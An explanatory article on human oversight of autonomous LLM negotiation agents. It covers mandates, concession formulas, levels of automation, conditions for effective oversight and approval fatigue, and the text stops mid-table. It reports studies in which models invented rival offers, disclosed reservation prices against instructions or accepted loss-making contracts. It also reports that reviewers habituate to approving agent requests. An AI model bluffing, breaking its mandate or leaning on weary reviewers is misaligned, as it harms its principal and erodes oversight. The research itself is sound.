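# Human oversight of autonomous negotiation agents

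## What does an autonomous negotiation agent decide, and where can a person step in?

Negotiation is the process by which parties with partly opposed interests reach a joint decision, usually by exchanging offers until one side accepts or walks away. An autonomous negotiation agent is software that negotiates for someone and chooses its own offers, concessions and tactics. Computer scientists have built such agents since the 1990s. Many current ones run on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, and *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart and other large buyers already use such agents with suppliers. Human oversight means the ways the person or firm behind an agent can direct it, stop it or correct its results. An assistive negotiation tool raises fewer oversight problems because it only recommends or criticises moves, so a person can judge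 each move before making it.

### The terms of a bargain

Suppose a company needs 200 office chairs and leaves the purchase to an agent. The company is the principal, the party for whom the agent negotiates. The seller, whether a human salesperson or software, is the counterparty. The company tells the agent to open at $160 a chair and go no higher than $220, and gives it ten rounds to reach a deal. These instructions are part of the agent's mandate, which is everything the principal authorises or forbids in advance. The $220 is the company's reservation value, the worst price it would accept rather than walk away.

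The seller has a reservation value too, which the agent cannot see. Suppose it is $180. Any price between $180 and $220 then leaves both sides better off than no deal, and negotiation theorists call this range the zone of possible agreement. The gain over no deal is called the surplus. At $195 the company gains $25 a chair, or $5,000 on the order, and the seller gains $15 a chair, or $3,000. The total is $8,000 at every price in the zone, so haggling over price alone moves money from one side to the other. Adding a second issue can increase the total. For example, a buyer in no hurry might accept late delivery in return for a discount that the seller is glad to give. If the seller's minimum were $230, there would be no zone, and the agent should leave without a deal.

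Within the range both sides can accept, the final price depends heavily on who is bargaining. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared people with four small OpenAI models in negotiations over a house worth $235,000 to the buyer and $225,000 to the seller. The median human deal was $230,000, the exact midpoint. Two of the models, each playing both sides, settled at a median of $225,000, which gave the buyer the whole surplus. Both prices were within the buyer's and seller's limits. Newer and larger models may well divide the surplus differently.

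A concession is an offer that is worse for one's own side than one's previous offer, such as the chair buyer's move from $160 to $165. A tactic is a way of influencing the counterparty, such as opening with an extreme number to pull later offers towards it (anchoring), bluffing about a rival supplier, delaying, or offering several terms as a package.

### One turn of the agent

In each turn the agent reads the latest message, estimates the other side's limits, chooses an offer and a tactic, writes a reply, and decides whether to accept or leave. Agents that follow fixed rules handle these tasks separately. In *Decoupling Negotiating Agents to Explore the Space of Negotiation Strategies*, Baarslag, Hindriks and colleagues broke down 21 entrants to an annual competition for automated negotiators into their components and found that most fitted one design, with a bidding strategy, an acceptance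 condition and in many cases a model of the opponent. When it receives a bid, such an agent updates its opponent model, works out its own next bid, and only then decides whether to accept the bid it received. An LLM agent may do all of this in a single stretch of generated text.

A rule-based agent can read terms easily because they arrive as numbers in labelled fields. An LLM agent receives prose, which software has to convert back into terms. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between LLM agents and found four contracts in which the model had put the price per unit in the field for the total payment. In the chair example, that error would record a total of $195 instead of $39,000.

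Rule-based systems tend to make their estimates of the opponent explicit. *ChargingBoul* (2025) describes an agent that holds out against a stubborn opponent until it calculates that the opponent has come within about 15% of its minimum, and then concedes sharply. An LLM's estimates are harder to inspect. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had 13 LLM agents bargain with a simulated counterpart whose limit, urgency and stance were hidden from the agents but known to the researchers, and compared those values with the beliefs the agents reported. The agents differed in accuracy, though a reported belief may not be the one that drives the next offer. Baarslag and colleagues also point out that an agent can predict its opponent's preferences very well and still do badly because it concedes too quickly.

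*Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents* (Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, 1998) gives three families of formula for choosing an offer. With the first, the agent concedes as the deadline nears. With the second, it concedes as a resource runs low, such as the number of rival suppliers still in the talks. With the third, it imitates the counterparty's concessions. The agent can also use a weighted mix of them. The paper calls these formulas "tactics", a narrower use of the word than the one above. LLM agents have no fixed set of options like this. A prompt in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) tells the model to list five strategies in every turn, justify and state its choice, and then write the message. Agents can make choices that the principal would not want. In the house sale, one of the models that Shah and colleagues tested invented an alternative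 offer 7% of the time, compared with 3% for people.

Before LLMs, automated negotiators worked in structured settings without language, as *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) recounts, so an agent's reply was simply its bid. Language gives an LLM agent more ways to persuade and more ways to make mistakes. For example, several of the sellers in the house sale disclosed their minimum price early, against instructions. Language also affects how the surplus is divided. When Liang and Xu allowed only numeric offers between two copies of GPT-5-mini, the buyer's share of the surplus rose from 41.9% to 51.3%.

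In the model of Faratin and colleagues, the agent accepts an offer if it is better for the agent than the counter-offer it is about to send, and breaks off once its deadline has passed. An LLM agent typically works from an instruction. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) prompted buyer agents to accept only offers within budget. A second model then classed each reply as accept, reject or continue, and no person took part. Liang and Xu likewise told their agents to refuse loss-making contracts, but the weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest tier never did. Liang and Xu deliberately left out the approval layers, cost checks and human sign-off that surround commercial systems, so the figures are for the models alone.

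Some designs combine the two kinds of agent. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (Nguyen, Wang and Bras, 2026) describes a system in which a formula sets every price that a freight broker offers to a trucking company, and an LLM only puts the price into words. In simulated talks, the formula saved about as much money as a 20-billion-parameter LLM that set its own prices. This design helps oversight because anyone can recompute each offer afterwards.

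### How fast the agent gives ground

The deadline-driven rule of Faratin and colleagues is still in use, and Nguyen and colleagues build on it. In its simplest form:

offer(t) = opening + (limit − opening) × (t/T)^(1/β)

Here t is the current round, T is the last round, and β (beta) is a positive number that sets the shape of the path. At the start, t/T is zero and the agent offers its opening price. At the deadline, t/T is one and the agent offers its limit. With β below 1, the agent concedes little until late, a style known as Boulware. With β above 1, it is a Conceder and makes most of its concessions early. Sierra, Faratin and Jennings also set out the full version in *A Service-Oriented Negotiation Model between Autonomous Agents*. It has one more constant, which allows a first offer some way inside the permitted range. The formula above sets that constant to zero.

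For the chairs, the opening offer is $160, the limit is $220 and T is 10. In round 5, t/T is 0.5. If β = 0.5, the exponent is 2, and 0.5 squared is 0.25, so the agent offers 160 + 60 × 0.25 = $175. If β = 2, the exponent is 0.5, and the square root of 0.5 is about 0.71, so the agent offers about $202.

| Round | β = 0.5 (Boulware) | β = 1 (even steps) | β = 2 (Conceder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $161 | $166 | $179 |
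| 3 | $165 | $178 | $193 |
| 5 | $175 | $190 | $202 |
| 8 | $198 | $208 | $214 |
| 10 | $220 | $220 | $220 |

The gap in round 5 is $27 a chair, or roughly $5,500 on the order. It also affects whether the agent makes a deal in that round. Suppose the seller asks $200 just before the agent's fifth offer. The Conceder was about to offer $202, so it accepts. The Boulware agent was about to offer $175, so it refuses. It would accept $200 only in round 9, when its own next offer would be about $209, and by waiting it runs a greater risk that the seller leaves. Both agents obey the $220 limit throughout, so a principal who controls only the limit does not control the concessions, which determine most of the money at stake in this purchase.

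The limit does affect the agent's earlier offers. If the company raised it to $240, the Boulware agent would offer $180 in round 5 instead of $175. Zhu and colleagues similarly found that LLM buyers compromised more readily when they had a large budget, although their instructions were to get the lowest possible price. Nguyen and colleagues' broker instead concedes towards a separate target price, and the maximum is only the price at which it walks away. Software also sets the broker's β for each shipment from the width of the price range, so no person chooses the concession speed for individual deals.

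An LLM agent that sets its own prices has no β to adjust, so how fast it concedes depends on the model and the prompt. Liang and Xu gave each agent a discount factor, the share of a deal's value that remains after each further round. These factors explained 90% of the variation in how the surplus was divided in their experiment. Setting them therefore had a strong effect on the outcome, though both agents knew both factors, which real bargainers rarely do. Zhang and colleagues specified less, giving their agents a reservation value and letting them decide how to bargain within it. The leading models closed nearly all the possible deals but won different amounts of surplus against the same simulated counterparts.

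### Where a person can act

"Without real-time control" here means that the person doesn't see any of the agent's moves before it sends them. A manager who reads the transcript a minute later, or gets an alert when the price passes $210, still lacks real-time control. Speed is one reason for this arrangement. A round between two LLM agents takes seconds, according to Liang and Xu, so all ten rounds over the chairs could be finished within a few minutes. A person can still act before the talks, during them, when the deal becomes binding, or afterwards.

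Before the talks, the principal writes the mandate. For the chairs, the mandate covers the $220 and the opening price. It should also cover how quickly the agent concedes, which trade-offs it may offer and which bluffs it may not make. In many LLM systems, the principal has no further input. The agents in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), which bargain over a car, receive their preferences once, in an opening prompt. After that, software gives them only the dialogue so far, the current offer and a block of instructions.

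During the talks, the agent can hand a decision back to a person (escalation), or a person can replace or cancel a move that the agent has chosen (override). Without real-time control, an override is possible only if the agent pauses before sending the move. The person can also stop the talks or change the mandate midway, but a new mandate can make the agent retreat from an earlier offer. Suppose the company cuts its limit to $190 after round 7, when the Boulware agent has just offered $189.40. The formula now gives $179.20 for round 8, so the agent would lower its offer by $10.20. Nguyen and colleagues, who work on freight negotiations where prices shift mid-conversation, note that trucking companies read such a retreat as bad faith. Their system finds the point on the new curve that matches the last offer and continues from there, or holds the last offer if it already exceeds the new target.

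At commitment, the principal can require ratification, which means the terms don't bind until it approves them, or keep a veto window, a fixed period in which it can cancel a deal that would otherwise take effect. If the purchasing manager sees a price of $198 at this point, it looks good against a limit of $220, but the manager can't tell from the price whether the agent held out for it or gave way in the second round.

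Afterwards, the principal can read the record, look for forbidden tactics, change the mandate for the next purchase and, where the contract or the law allows it, undo the deal. The transcript will contain every offer and argument, but probably not the seller's $180, without which the company can't tell how much of the $8,000 its agent won.

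## How does supervising an agent that acts differ from using a tool that advises?

If an assistive tool recommends offering $175 for the chairs in round 5, the purchasing manager can send that figure, change it to $180, or ignore it. A bad recommendation does no harm unless the manager adopts it. If an autonomous agent sends the $175 offer itself, the seller may reply before the manager knows about it. To have the same control over the agent, the manager would have to learn in time that there was a reason to interrupt it.

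### Software that leaves the offer to a person

For decades, researchers have built assistive tools called negotiation support systems. *Negotiation Via the World Wide Web* (Kersten and Noronha, 1997) describes one called INSPIRE, which managers, engineers and students from over 50 countries used in 281 two-party negotiations. In the exercise, a bicycle maker and a parts supplier had to agree on price, delivery, payment and returns. Each issue had a few set options, which made 180 possible packages.

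Each negotiator first rated how much each issue mattered, then the options within each issue, and finally several complete packages. INSPIRE used these ratings to fit a utility function, a formula that gives any package a score. During the talks it scored the offers and plotted the scores over time, so a negotiator could see who had conceded and by how much. Negotiators still wrote and sent every offer themselves and decided which to accept. Kersten and Noronha could have made the system recommend counteroffers, but they wanted to study cultural differences in bargaining and thought that strong guidance might reduce those differences.

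INSPIRE became more active only after the two people had reached a deal. It then checked whether another package would raise one side's score without lowering the other's. If so, it showed them five such packages, and they could take one, build another, or keep their deal.

Other systems give advice during the talks. *A Survey of Decision Support Mechanisms for Negotiation* (Aydoğan and Jonker, 2023) describes eAgora, which shows the user five alternative offers and criticises offers the user is about to send, for example because they concede too much. Another system, the Pocket Negotiator, suggests a single offer when the user requests one. Its users can also pick an offer from a graph, but they can click only on offers that the software estimates to be efficient, meaning that no other offer would be better for one side without being worse for the other. Even a tool that only advises therefore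 influences its user through what it displays.

The evidence on whether such tools help is mixed. Aydoğan and Jonker report early experiments in which supported negotiators reached better joint results, but they also report a later experiment that did not confirm that support leads to more, better or fairer agreements. They expect advice to work better when the software provides it automatically than when the user has to ask for it.

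One system can also both advise a user and act on its own. In *Negotiation Support Systems and Software Agents*, Kersten and Lo drew on their experience with INSPIRE to propose an environment that separates the functions that support a user from those that software carries out by itself.

### Levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, described this difference with a ten-level scale that later work on automation has used widely. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one action, and at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. Level 6 gives the person a limited time to veto the action before the computer goes ahead. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the person altogether. A tool that recommends $175 for the chairs is at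 level 4, while an agent that sends $175 and then shows the manager what it did is at level 7.

A single number doesn't fully describe how automated a system is, because a designer can automate each stage of a task to a different degree. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. INSPIRE automated much of the analysis but left the choice and the action to the person, whereas the chair agent automates all four stages.

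Parasuraman and colleagues also note that automation changes people's work as well as reducing it, and can create new demands for coordination. A manager stops writing offers and starts supervising an agent, which takes different skills. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes the spread of jobs in which operators have "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". A buyer whose agent is halfway through a ten-round negotiation is in much the same position.

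### One model as Advisor, Coach and Delegate

To measure the effect of who makes the move, an experimenter has to change only that and keep the software the same. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) did this in *Choose Your Agent*, giving 243 people in 81 groups of three access to the same language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three different roles. (A different team wrote *The Automated but Risky Game*.)

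The groups played a trading game. Each player began with ten chips in each of four colours. Everyone valued a green chip at $0.50, but the players had private values for the other colours, so a chip might be worth more to another player. On each turn one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, one of them was picked at random to make the trade. The game ended after nine turns, and the players kept any value they had gained. A group's score was its total gain divided by the largest gain possible in that game.

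Every group played three games, one with each role, in random order:

- The Advisor recommended an offer or a reply and gave a reason. The player could accept or revise the recommendation.
- The Coach commented on a move that the player had drafted. The player could use the feedback or disregard it.
- The Delegate chose a move and carried it out. The player could read its reasoning but could not veto or change the move.

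On each turn, players could also act without the AI, and the other players could not tell whether they had. A player who disliked the Delegate's last move could therefore take the next turn without it. The company buying chairs has less control if its agent runs through all ten rounds unattended.

After the games, Zhu and colleagues asked the players which role they would want if they played again. The table gives their answers and the main results. Joint surplus is the combined gain of the two players who traded.

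| | Advisor | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who preferred this role | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| Change in group score from the human baseline | +0.006 | +0.026 | +0.084 |
| Proposals made with the AI | 54.9% | 43.4% | 48.5% |
| Proposals accepted | 44.4% | 51.0% | 48.3% |
| Joint surplus per accepted trade, AI-assisted offers | 3.201 | 2.900 | 3.290 |
| Joint surplus per accepted trade, manual offers | 2.678 | 2.746 | 3.110 |

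The remaining 21% of players wanted no AI at all. People who preferred the Advisor often said that it helped them play well, and many mentioned keeping control. The instructions deliberately left out the fact that the model bargained better than people in this game, so it was reasonable for players to want to check its moves.

The group results point weakly the other way. Groups without AI scored 0.537 on average, or about 54% of the possible gain, and access to the Delegate raised this by 0.084, to about 0.62. The p-value for this difference is 0.033 before correction, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time. But Zhu and colleagues tested three roles against the baseline, and each extra test makes a chance finding more likely. To correct for this, they multiplied the Delegate's p-value, the smallest of the three, by three. The result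 is 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The abstract describes the Delegate's effect on groups as significant, while the paper's table of results lists it as a suggestive trend.

Another weakness is that the baseline came from an earlier study of 216 people. The recruitment, pay and rules were the same, but the participants or the platform may have changed since then. A supplementary analysis avoided this problem by comparing individual scores in the Advisor and Delegate games directly. It found no significant difference after adjusting for how often players and their opponents used the AI (p = 0.277).

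The time limit also put the roles that let a person review the move at a disadvantage. Players had 60 seconds to make a proposal, and the model took 10.55 seconds on average to respond. An Advisor user had to read the recommendation and decide in the time left, whereas the Delegate's move went straight through. Players still used the Advisor for more proposals than the Delegate, so the delay didn't deter them altogether, but it may well have made their reviewing worse. A purchasing manager with an afternoon to consider an offer would not be under this pressure.

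For the company buying chairs, the more important figure is the gain to the individual. Access to the Delegate raised individual scores by 0.028, with a p-value of 0.067 before correction and 0.20 after. In the Delegate games, players who never used the AI for a proposal averaged 0.218, slightly more than the 0.201 of those who did. Good bargainers may have preferred to make their own proposals, so this doesn't mean delegating hurt anyone. But the experiment gives little evidence that it benefited the person who delegated.

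### Do people's edits destroy value?

Zhu and colleagues attribute the Delegate's advantage to a "human filter". With the Advisor and the Coach, they argue, people bypass, change or ignore the model's good proposals, so fewer of them reach the other players. Advisor users changed 29.4% of the offers the model recommended. Of these changes, 49.1% made the trade smaller and 37.1% made it larger, and the average change was a cut of 0.58 chips. Only 30.5% of Coach users revised an offer after the feedback. When deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, Coach users kept to their first decision 96% of the time.

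However, the trading results don't suggest that the edits did much damage. AI-assisted offers in the Advisor games, which appear to include the edited ones, produced a surplus of 3.201 per accepted trade, compared with 3.290 in the Delegate games. Manual offers differed far more, at 2.678 in the Advisor games and 3.110 in the Delegate games. Weighted by the number of trades, they account for about 85% of the gap in surplus per trade between the two kinds of game. How often players bypassed the AI can't explain the gap either, because they bypassed the Delegate slightly more often than the Advisor.

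Manual offers were better when a Delegate was available, and Zhu and colleagues think this is because the Delegate's proposals raised the quality of the offers around them. But about as many AI-assisted trades went through in the Advisor games (158, against 160 in the Delegate games), at nearly the same quality, and manual offers there didn't improve. Zhu and colleagues accept that selection probably explains part of the difference. A skilled player might consult an Advisor but be unwilling to hand a turn to a Delegate, and would then raise the average for manual play in the Delegate games. They suggest requiring some players to delegate, which would separate the two explanations.

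The average proposal was worth about 1.30 in the Advisor games, 1.44 in the Coach games and 1.55 in the Delegate games, calculated as the share of proposals accepted times the average surplus per trade. About half of the gap between Advisor and Delegate comes from the lower acceptance rate in the Advisor games. Players who used the Advisor accepted 40.3% of the offers they received, while others in the same games accepted 49.8%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that reading the model's reasoning made people stricter, which would mean that some of the loss came from people following the advice.

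When Zhu and colleagues simulated groups made up entirely of agents, the groups scored 0.595, compared with roughly 0.62 for the Delegate groups, where people still made about half the proposals themselves. The difference is small enough to be chance, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the human filter explanation. If human involvement were the main thing holding groups back, removing it should have produced a higher score.

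An edit that lowers the measured surplus isn't necessarily a mistake. A player who doesn't know what the others' chips are worth to them may cut the size of a trade to make it more acceptable. The Coach games had the smallest trades on average, at 10.2 chips, and the highest acceptance rate. Other edits may express a sense of fairness. Zhu and colleagues note that people tend to favour even swaps, such as one chip for one chip, which can build trust between people who will deal with each other again. The players were anonymous and would not deal with each other after the game, so their scores didn't include this benefit. The surveys covered why players preferred a role but not why they had changed a particular offer, so the data can't be used to separate errors from caution or fairness.

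The same problem would come up in the chair purchase. Suppose the tool recommends $182 in round 6, but the manager offers $190 because this supplier rushed an order for the company last winter. If the seller accepts, the company pays $1,600 more than it would have at $182. A measure based on price alone would count that as a loss. The manager might consider it a fair price for a supplier who will help again, or might have lost patience. A manager using an assistive tool can take last winter's favour into account during the negotiation, whereas an autonomous agent can do so only if somebody put it in the mandate.

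### When a person's review improves the result

Experiments on other tasks suggest that the value of human review depends on whether the person or the software is better at the task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23.

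People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In over 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is also how the Advisor works.

Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment in which participants had to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. When the same set-up used photographs of birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the software. If so, an experienced buyer might improve on a tool's offers, while a novice would often replace good offers with worse ones.

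A follow-up covers only generative AI, which writes text or makes images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human-AI combinations again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combinations did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.35). AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction, and the human checks were small, so the data may contain errors.

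Neither review answers the question for negotiation. In the 2024 experiments, people mostly chose from a fixed set of options, often with a correct answer, whereas a negotiator's best move depends on how the other side will respond. Both reviews also count only what the experimenters measured, so an override made for fairness would appear as a loss here too.

The 2026 review found that combinations of a person and an AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, although that analysis was exploratory and can't show that the division caused the improvement. A mandate divides the work in a similar way, which could help if the company can identify its own priorities more accurately than the model can and the model haggles better than the company's staff.

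### Who catches a mistake

With an assistive tool, a person reads each draft before it goes out. A manager would probably notice if a draft contract for many chairs gave the price of one chair, $195, as the total payment. If an agent concludes the contract on its own, the first person to read that figure may work for the seller. The seller will certainly object, because it would lose nearly the whole payment, but it has much less reason to mention an error that costs the buyer money.

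People who see one sound recommendation after another may start approving them without reading, so human review is an imperfect safeguard. An unattended agent doesn't need anyone's attention, but it relies on a mandate that someone wrote before knowing what the seller would propose. If the seller offers a cheaper model of chair at $170, a manager would ask about the quality, but an agent whose mandate covers only price might accept because $170 is well below the limit.

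The table compares the two kinds of system for a purchase like this one, where the agent works without real-time control.

| | Assistive negotiation tool | Autonomous negotiation agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the person sees | Each recommendation before it goes out | Offers already sent, or only the final terms |
| When the person decides | At every move | When writing the mandate, and wherever the agent has to stop |
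| What an override does | Replaces a draft that the seller never sees | Replaces a move only if the agent pauses first; the seller has already seen earlier offers |
| Who notices an error | The person reading the draft | An automated check, a later reviewer or the counterparty |
| What breaks first | The person's attention | The mandate, when the seller proposes something it doesn't cover |

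## What makes human intervention meaningful rather than nominal?

To prevent harm, a person needs more than formal authority. A company can give its purchasing manager the right to reject any deal the agent reaches, but that right may offer no protection if the manager sees only the final price, has 300 other deals to approve that day, or finds that the agent has already accepted.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

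*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) draws on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science. It takes the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argues that a person is an effective overseer if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Each is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

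Causal power means the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues contrast this with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. In the chair purchase, a reject button is a pseudo-option if the agent has already sent a binding acceptance. They still count an option as real if it is merely unattractive.

Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it. The manager needs to know more than the final price of $198. Suppose that in round 6 the seller offered $188 for delivery three weeks later, and the agent turned it down. A manager who knows the company is in no hurry would want to reopen that offer, but can do so only if the record shows it. The manager also needs the sequence of offers and any quotes from other sellers. Without such comparisons, a principal may never notice that a deal is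 worse than it could have been.

The order in which the manager sees information also matters. Sterz and colleagues note that a system's output can act as an anchor, making people selectively aware of facts that fit it. One remedy they discuss is having people form their own view first. The manager could write down a reasonable price for the chairs before opening the agent's deal.

Self-control means that the person can choose any available course of action and carry it out, which requires staying attentive. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles and whose mind wanders because so little happens. A manager's mind might wander in the same way over dozens of uneventful negotiations. Time pressure also reduces self-control, because a person can't take in the relevant information in only a few seconds, and with even less time can't press the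 button to intervene.

An overseer has fitting intentions when they want to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due. A purchasing manager whose bonus depends on the number of deals closed has a reason to approve bad ones. Requiring a written explanation for every rejection can also lead managers to approve bad deals if they expect to struggle with the explanation. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research into job design, suggests that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely, although designers may not be able to stop someone with a conflict of interest from doing the job badly.

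### Green's objection and the replies

According to Sterz and colleagues, a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the result. A manager who lacks them can't fairly be blamed for a bad deal, but may be blamed anyway. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) had already made this complaint about the public sector. He surveyed 41 policy documents on the oversight of algorithms that help officials make decisions, such as whether to release a defendant before trial.

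Green argues that policies requiring human oversight assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, while most of the evidence suggests that they can't do so reliably. The requirement then makes a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt without making it safer. It also moves the blame from the leaders who chose the algorithm to the official who approved its output.

Much of his evidence concerns automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system instead of checking independently. People fail to act when the system gives no alert, or follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. People can also override a system too often. Judges in several parts of the United States have often rejected an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, which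 has inflated detention rates.

Explanations don't reliably solve the problem. Green cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust recommendations more, even when the recommendations were incorrect. An agent's fluent account of why $198 was the best available price might likewise reassure the manager whether or not it was true.

Green would keep human judgement, but he proposes that an agency should first justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then obtain public approval. If officials would have to override the algorithm regularly, the agency should improve it or stop using it. A company could adopt part of this proposal by testing its reviewers on deals with known faults before relying on their oversight.

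In reply, Sterz and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed and cite cases in which human operators did identify errors by automated systems. They also report a method that improved accuracy on certain tasks. The software produces a set of answers with a known probability of containing the right one, and a person chooses only when the set has more than one answer. Green himself mentions an evaluation in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) evaluates oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. On this view, success depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether the available interventions work.

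These replies defend oversight that someone has designed and tested, while Green criticises oversight that a policy merely requires. The two sides mainly disagree about how often careful design will be enough. Green's definition also covers only a person's judgement when an algorithm produces a particular decision, so his objection applies most directly to a manager who ratifies deals one by one. It applies less directly to a mandate or a hard limit, though those could also falsely reassure a company.

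### Attention as the bottleneck

Most of the recent evidence on how people supervise agents comes from coding and office work, so it is only a rough guide to bargaining. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied the company that makes the Claude models, where staff use them heavily. By August 2026, the agents that employees directed interactively worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. Reading everything their agents wrote would have taken even non-technical staff half the working week.

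Hochstein (2026) reports in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that reading a week of agent output at 250 words a minute would take an estimated 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in the legal and policy group, 43 in finance and 424 in engineering and research, where the total exceeds the 168 hours in a week. Nobody needs to read every word, so these figures measure the volume of text rather than the amount of checking required. They still show that engineers can't supervise their agents by reading everything.

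People therefore have to choose what to look at, and the agents give them little help. Hochstein quotes an engineer who complains that agents ask for attention as urgently for a juice box as for a bleeding finger. If a negotiation agent flagged a packaging change and a doubled price with equal urgency, the manager would have to read both messages to learn which mattered.

Agents also have to wait for people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that waiting for human input accounted for 80% of elapsed time in Claude sessions at one AI company. Waiting usually only delays a coding agent's work, but it could cause a negotiation agent to lose the seller. Supervision also takes up working time. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the share of employees' interactive sessions spent setting up, directing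 and supervising agents rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. All of these figures come from the company's study of itself.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the habit of approving one request after another without much thought. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission to take an action but reject 39% of the plans it shows them before starting work.

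Most requests are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

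An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers had refused six of the 116 it let through, so the check and the testers together would have stopped 943. A person who reviews deals after a software check may also add little, unless they know something the software doesn't, such as the favour the chair supplier did last winter.

Anthropic commissioned the experiment and published the results in support of making the automated check the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose. Because the figures cover only dangerous commands, they don't show how often the testers or the software would have blocked a safe one. An experienced buyer reviewing a real contract might do much better than the testers, but a bad deal may be harder to spot than a dangerous command because its price can look reasonable on its own.

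Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence in *Habituation at the Gate*, which analysed 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The 400 reviewers approved 30.1% of submissions in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8% in the later half. They also wrote 22% fewer comments per review in the last tenth of their experience than in the first. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so a general rise in leniency doesn't explain the change.

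Better code might explain the rise in approval rates, and Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality directly. They think declining scrutiny is the more likely cause because the reviewers whose approval rates rose also tended to comment less. But reviewers have less to comment on when code has fewer faults, so that pattern fits both explanations. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) finds the same link between experience and approval, but it uses the same dataset, so it isn't independent confirmation. The median time before a review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which could be long enough for a seller's offer to expire.

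Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced users of Claude Code approve its actions manually less often than new users but interrupt it more. Newer users let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users interrupted it in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. The counts don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments.

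Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a different response to fatigue, in which the user approves a whole plan instead of each action. In the chair example, the manager would approve the mandate once instead of ten separate offers.

### How much a reviewer catches

The value of reviewing every deal depends on how many deals are bad, how many of those the reviewer catches and how many good deals the reviewer stops by mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's agents make 1,000 deals, of which 2% are bad, and that the reviewer catches 80% of the bad deals and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones.

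The reviewer stops 16 of the 20 bad deals and 49 of the 980 good ones, so about three quarters of the 65 stopped deals are good. Colleagues who have to reopen the good deals will probably complain, which gives the reviewer a reason to stop fewer.

Suppose that each bad deal would lose the company $5,000. Suppose also that when the company reopens a good deal, one seller in five walks away and the company loses a surplus of $5,000, so a false alarm costs $1,000 on average. The review prevents losses of $80,000 and causes losses of $49,000, a net gain of $31,000 before the reviewer's pay. If each transcript has 2,000 words, reading them all at 250 words a minute takes 133 hours, more than three working weeks.

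A reviewer may not stay attentive for that long. The table shows what happens if the reviewer's judgement gets worse or they start approving almost everything. The last row uses the 5% catch rate of the tired testers in Anthropic's experiment and an assumed drop in false alarms to 1%.

| Reviewer | Bad deals caught | Bad deals missed | False alarms | Deals approved | Net result before pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
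| Perfect | 20 | 0 | 0 | 98.0% | +$100,000 |
| Attentive (catches 80%, flags 5% of good deals) | 16 | 4 | 49 | 93.5% | +$31,000 |
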